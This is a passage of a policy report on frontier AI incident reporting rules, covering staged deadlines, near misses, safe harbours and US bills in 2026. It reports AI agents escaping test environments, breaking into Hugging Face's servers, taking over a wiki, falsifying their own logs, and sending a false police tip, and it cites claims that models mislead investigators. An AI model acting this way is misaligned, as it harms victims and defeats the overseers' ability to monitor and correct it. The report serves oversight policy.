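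An agency also has to be able to use the reports it receives. The FDA's 4.4 million device reports average more than 3,600 a day. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, which makes it hard to combine the information. CISA updated its voluntary form in November 2026 to make reports easier to compare.

Agencies that receive AI incident reports are more likely to lack experts than clerks. A single incident may involve thousands of agents and tens of thousands of messages, as the Hugging Face break-in did. An agency without specialists could receive a complete report within 72 hours and still take months to understand it.

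### Do staged reports answer these objections?

Staged reporting separates the warning from the explanation. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law covering important services such as energy and health care, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident. This warning can contain little more than whether the organisation suspects an attack and whether other countries may be affected. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report is normally due a month after that notification.

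This mostly solves the problem of thin early reports, because nobody expects the first one to explain the cause. A bare first notice also gives a plaintiff little to use, but the company still has to explain the cause eventually, so it still has a reason to write less.

Reporting in stages doesn't reduce the number of reportable incidents, and it requires more documents for each one. The burden grows when several laws apply. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR* describes a European Commission proposal for a single entry point for reports under NIS2, the GDPR and three other EU laws. The member states would prefer each country to run its own entry point. Either arrangement could save companies from sending the same facts to several offices, but officials would still have to read the reports.

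NIS2 is too recent to provide much evidence that staged reporting works, since member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law. But Wei and Heim think it may suit severe AI incidents, because the first report lets officials decide whether to respond while the company investigates. The EU's Code of Practice already uses staged reporting, but the California and New York laws make later updates optional.

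### Combining compulsory and voluntary reports

Dixon and Frase recommend a hybrid system with compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from organisations and professionals, and a channel for the public. Each group is likely to know different things. In US records of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, for example, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%, according to Wei and Heim.

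Voluntary reporting seldom produces as many reports as compulsory reporting. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from manufacturers, which are legally required to submit them. Voluntary channels are more useful for near misses and for events that fall outside the legal definition.

The two kinds of reporting can undermine each other if the same office handles both, because a regulator must be able to punish serious violations and the threat of punishment discourages candour. Wei and Heim found that systems designed for both purposes are rare, and suggested that separate systems may be necessary, as in aviation. In a survey of health-care providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

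An AI company might have to report a break-in to a regulator within days but be allowed to report near misses confidentially to a research agency. The rules would need to distinguish carefully between the two kinds of report. If confidential reporting also protected a company from penalties for missing a compulsory deadline, the company could avoid those penalties by reporting a serious incident to the agency as a near miss.

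Dixon and Frase also recommend an independent board to investigate the causes of major AI incidents, like the one for transport accidents. The quality of a company's first report would then matter less, provided the board could obtain the company's records.

### What carries over to AI

The arguments about warnings and evidence apply well when an AI agent breaks into a computer system, because the victim needs to change the same passwords and save the same logs as after an attack by a person. They apply less well to manipulation or gradual loss of control, where there may be no clear victim to warn and no moment when the incident began.

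The measured effects on identity theft do not carry over to AI incidents. Identity theft is common enough that researchers can detect a change of a few percent across states. Catastrophic AI incidents are rare, and only a handful of companies build the models involved, so no similar study could show whether a reporting law had prevented one. Near misses are more common, but the number found would depend on how hard each company looked.

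NASA's confidential system also relies heavily on reports from individual aviation workers. An AI company reporting its own incident is more like the railway companies, most of which declined to join. Wei and Heim point out that competition between AI companies may discourage sharing, and that the labour unions that help run some aviation schemes barely exist in the AI industry. A confidential channel for individual engineers would be closer to the aviation model than another agreement among companies would be.

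Acting on a warning may also be harder for other developers than replacing a faulty part is for an airline. Wei and Heim note that a company can often patch a security flaw, whereas a model's unsafe behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove. After an early warning, another developer could still disconnect a test from the internet while it looks for a better solution.

The evidence is not enough to decide between a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline, but the choice depends partly on how the report will be used. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were spreading through its servers within three days of the start of the intrusion. A victim in that position needs a warning within hours, while a competitor redesigning its tests can wait several weeks for a reliable account of the cause.

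## Which changes to the reporting rules would have caught these incidents?

A shorter deadline alone would not have brought any of the 2026 incidents to California's attention, because none of them clearly met the state's definition of a critical safety incident. Most reformers therefore want to change what companies must report and what happens afterwards. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations. Under them, governments would require reports of near misses, and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and independent investigators would examine the serious ones. Developers would make their agents easier to trace, preserve specified data and fix whatever failed, and those that report early and candidly would get some legal protection.

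### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that the state laws require a company to know too much before it reports. A model's deception is reportable only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but officials may need the report to work out whether the risk has increased. They would base reporting on whether the government would learn something about risk from an event. The examples they suggest include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking or biology, and failures of safety or security.

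Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would also drop the injury requirement. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the same four types of incident as the state laws, but it would make theft of a model's weights and loss of control reportable even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give them seven days. It covers a model's attempts to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access, whether or not they succeed.

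OpenAI made a narrower proposal on 21 August, when it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

The table applies each definition to the incidents, assuming that the law covered the model and that OpenAI's definition also triggered a report.

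| Incident | FRONTIER Act | Moran's bill | OpenAI's definition | Arnold and Llerena's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's test runs | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| German wiki | Probably | Probably | Doubtful | Yes |
| RubyGems | If the researchers are right | If the researchers are right | Unclear | If the researchers are right |
| Visa applications | Unclear | Doubtful | No | Yes |
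| False police tip | Unclear | Doubtful | No | Yes |

The visa applications and the police tip are hard to classify because the models used public channels and did not have to break in or evade anyone. A rule about hacking would miss both incidents, and the FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control". Arnold and Llerena's criteria would cover them, but a company could reasonably ask how unexpected an event must be before it has to report it. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting an agency refine the definition by regulation.

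OpenAI would have struggled to use the testing exemption in Moran's bill for the Hugging Face break-in. The bill exempts a model's behaviour during a test only if the behaviour was caused solely by a test designed to elicit it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly once deployed. OpenAI's test used the ExploitGym benchmark to measure hacking rather than escapes onto the internet, and one of the models involved was apparently already on sale.

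The FRONTIER Act keeps the 10^26 compute threshold, so it might not have covered the Anthropic incidents. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Moran's bill would have the Commerce Department set "capability or other thresholds" within 180 days. Those thresholds could cover efficient models, but whether they do would be uncertain until the department sets them.

In Europe, the main dispute is whether the AI Act applies to models in testing. GovAI's recommendation on training, evaluation and internal use would settle that dispute if the EU wrote it into the Act. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, so the change would matter most for companies less willing to report.

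### Would the report have come in time?

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in about a day after discovering it, faster than either bill would have required. An earlier report would have had to rely on the warning signs. If the bills had been law and each sign had been enough to start the reporting period, OpenAI would have faced these deadlines:

| What OpenAI had seen | FRONTIER Act, 72 hours | Moran's bill, 7 days |
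|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alert on 27 June | 30 June | 4 July |
| Security incident opened on 5 July | 8 July | 12 July |
| Link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 23 July | 27 July |

A 72-hour deadline counted from 5 July would have produced a report on 8 July, one day before the intrusion began. A seven-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, while the agents were spreading through Hugging Face's servers. A report based on the sighting in late May could have reached the government a month before the attack. This is the best argument for including near misses in the reporting rules, since reporting the May sighting could have given much more warning than shortening the deadline from seven days to 72 hours.

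It is less certain that OpenAI would have had to report in May, because only one of its teams had seen the agents' message board. A near-miss rule would need to treat anything known to the people running a test as known to the company, or require those people to pass it on.

Officials would also have needed to act on the warning. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A few agents exchanging messages would hardly have met that test. Officials could still have asked OpenAI how it knew the agents were contained, which might have led the company to check more carefully.

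### How to define a near miss

AI agents constantly attempt actions they should not take, so a duty to report every blocked attempt would overwhelm an agency with trivial cases. Wei and Heim noted that AI incidents still had no agreed definition in July 2025, so a legislature cannot simply adopt an existing one.

Moran's bill requires developers to report a near miss if serious harm was reasonably likely and only something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented it. If an agent escaped from a test and attacked a hospital, but failed because the hospital happened to have repaired the flaw it was trying to exploit that morning, the developer would have to report it. If the developer's own monitoring had stopped the agent, the near-miss clause would not apply.

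This would limit the number of reports and focus attention on cases where the safeguards failed. But the harm must also have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, which would exclude the German wiki and the police tip. The near-miss clause has less effect than it seems to, because the bill already covers a model's attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access. An agent's escape attempt could be reportable even if the safeguards work, so there could still be a very large number of reports.

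Arnold and Llerena suggest using periodic reports for less urgent matters and letting companies combine and anonymise some of the information. A developer might report an escape within days but send a quarterly count of blocked attempts, grouped by the safeguard that stopped them. A rise from ten blocked attempts in one quarter to 400 in the next would be worth investigating even if each case was trivial. These counts could go in the summaries of internal-use risk that California and New York already require from large developers.

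An agency could also accept more reports if it had a good way to sort them. In the Carnegie Endowment's guide to SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues count sorting among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. An agency could start by asking whether an agent is still active and whether a victim needs a warning. On that basis, the Hugging Face break-in would have needed attention within hours, while the visa applications could have waited for an engineer to examine why a practice website failed.

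### Incidents the developer had not noticed

A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have exposed the false police tip before late September, because Anthropic had not noticed it. Nor would it have exposed Anthropic's test intrusions sooner. They began in April, but the company found them only when it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says it could not confirm the attempted exploit at RubyGems, so a deadline might not have led to a report of that incident either. A deadline would most clearly have helped with the German wiki incident, which OpenAI had known about for weeks when Reuters revealed it.

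OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would address this problem more directly than a shorter deadline. But to catch the police tip, Anthropic would have had to look for unintended contact with the outside world as well as break-ins. A law also has to require a minimum level of monitoring. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do a risk assessment badly, or not at all, if a duty to report arises only from that assessment and the law does not say how thorough it must be.

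Victims can supply some of the missing reports. Hugging Face knew it was under attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and the RubyGems registry and the Philadelphia police both had records that could have exposed an incident. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), a summary of their memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should cover the whole chain of organisations that deploy a model. If a company downloads an open model and builds an agent with it, the model's developer may never see what the agent does, so the company running the agent, or the service hosting it, is better placed to report.

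They also want the rules to depend on an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, rather than on training compute. As evidence, they cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that open models, which anyone can download, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The known 2026 incidents came mostly from leading developers' own training and testing, so a rule for small deployers would have caught few of them. It would be more useful if the next incident involves an open model.

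Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. In the German wiki case, such a law could have forced OpenAI to disclose the takeover weeks earlier, if the law counted it as a hack. A rule requiring only confidential reports would have informed officials but not necessarily the wiki's owners. However, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the final copy of the White House's AI framework, which the White House showed to companies in early August, had no process for public incident reporting.

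### What should happen after a report

California's incident reports need little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a fuller report should answer, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had and how long the company took to detect the breach. They also ask whether the company had seen similar incidents before. That answer would have been particularly useful in July, because OpenAI's first statement did not mention the earlier warnings, which it disclosed five weeks later.

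GovAI also wants more reliable attribution, so that investigators can tell which agent acted and who was running it. If traffic from the agents that attacked Hugging Face had carried an identifier traceable to OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted the company at once. An agent should not control its own identifier, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified their logs. A developer could instead keep a separate record of each agent's actions and compare it with the victim's records.

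A rule could require companies to keep records of the model version, its instructions, its actions and the network traffic, and set a minimum period for each. If Anthropic had deleted the records of its test runs after 60 days, its July review would have missed the earliest intrusion, which happened in April.

An independent investigator could then examine the company's conduct as well as the model's behavior. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI with little success. Kara points out that EU rules do not require an independent external investigation either.

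Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department issue subpoenas and access company records, but mainly to check whether a developer had obeyed the reporting law. An inquiry into why a test environment failed might need broader powers. The FRONTIER Act would require the biggest developers to hire licensed verifiers with access to unredacted records. The verifiers would have to report any important limits on what they could see. The verifier requirement would apply only to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

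Investigators would also need technical evidence beyond a model's own account of what it did. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable way to minimise the problem.

Kara's final recommendation is that developers plan how to fix a failure, someone check the fix, and the industry share the lessons. OpenAI made repairs after the outage on 5 July and later resumed testing, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face. An outside check before testing resumed might have found that the repairs were inadequate. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that a configuration error had connected its tests to the internet, but in August one of its models submitted applications on a real visa website. The causes may have differed, but a regulator following up on the July disclosure would have had good reason to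 ask which other tests could reach real websites.

### Does a safe harbour weaken accountability?

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. GovAI recommends trying one to encourage early, candid reports. Under Moran's bill, for example, nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Governments also could not use the submitted information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

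The developer would still be liable for the incident if someone could prove the case with information obtained independently of the report. If OpenAI had filed a report under this bill, Hugging Face could not have used that report in a lawsuit, but could have used its own server logs and sought OpenAI's ordinary engineering records. Filing a report would not hide those records, because they already existed.

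The ban on using reports to regulate the developer is harder to defend. If a report revealed that a company's test environments were unsafe, a state might be unable to rely on it when ordering repairs. The bill makes an exception for responding to national security or public safety risks, but the company could dispute whether a particular risk qualified. A regulator might also struggle to prove that it had found its other evidence independently of the report. The ban would weaken accountability most when the company's report was the only source of information about the incident.

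IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests combining legal protection with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Moran's bill does some of this. It allows fines of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so a company that reported three weeks late could be fined up to $42 million. The bill's safe harbour would not prevent officials from using the report to enforce the deadline. Lawmakers could go further and remove the protection from a company that reported late or left out important facts.

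It is unclear how much a safe harbour would have changed in 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in quickly without one. Its delay over the German wiki reportedly had more to do with executives being busy with that break-in. Legal protection would not have helped Anthropic notice the police tip. The pilot scheme Kara recommends would at least show whether companies report more when they have that protection.

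### Who can afford stricter rules?

OpenAI opposed California's first frontier AI bill and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, so its request for a tougher law attracted some suspicion. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting established developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI itself had told Newsom that early-stage teams often could not absorb compliance costs. Kimura also accepts that the safeguards may be necessary.

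His objection applies more to monitoring than to reporting. OpenAI says its new security measures have required substantial engineering work and computing power. But a short notice to a regulator costs little, and a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can afford it. Extending the rules to everyone who deploys an agent would be much harder on small firms, and Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

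The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to report incidents but impose heavier duties, such as annual audits, only on large ones. A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Because it counts spending, this test would cover some well-funded companies that California's $500 million revenue test leaves out.

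Business Insider's Pranav Dixit suggested that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, noted that some companies now asking for regulation were trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI mocked parts of the post but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

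OpenAI's definition calls for caution more because it is narrow than because of the company's motives. It probably would not cover the German wiki, which company officials may already have known about when OpenAI proposed the definition on 21 August.

### Where the proposals stand

OpenAI made its request ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August, and there is no sign that the legislature amended SB 53's incident rules in time. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes two related bills that did become law. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that independently verify AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, who must meet the bill's requirements from 2029. These laws could supply the investigators that Kara wants, but they add no events to SB 53's list. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted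 in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) that compulsory outside audits could return under the next governor.

| Federal proposal | What it would do about incidents | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports within seven days, including some near misses | Referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June |
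| FRONTIER Act | Reports within 72 hours, with no injury needed for loss of control | Introduced on 23 July; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports, and government power to order a shutdown | Unveiled on 23 July |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer's AI safety bill | Not yet in legislative text | Outline released on 19 November |

Moran thinks a bill limited to reporting could pass more easily than a broad one (PYMNTS, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026). He also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act with Democrat Ted Lieu (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The third safety bill, from two Democrats and a Republican, exists only as an outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

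The FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Jay Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By the start of December, Trahan was instead reworking the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting. Her version would also let states keep stricter rules, whereas the original would have stopped California from adopting most of Kara's recommendations on its own.

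Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for safety rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House. Meanwhile, more than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of incidents through its members' contacts in industry and government. The caucus has no subpoena power, so it will depend on what companies choose to tell it.
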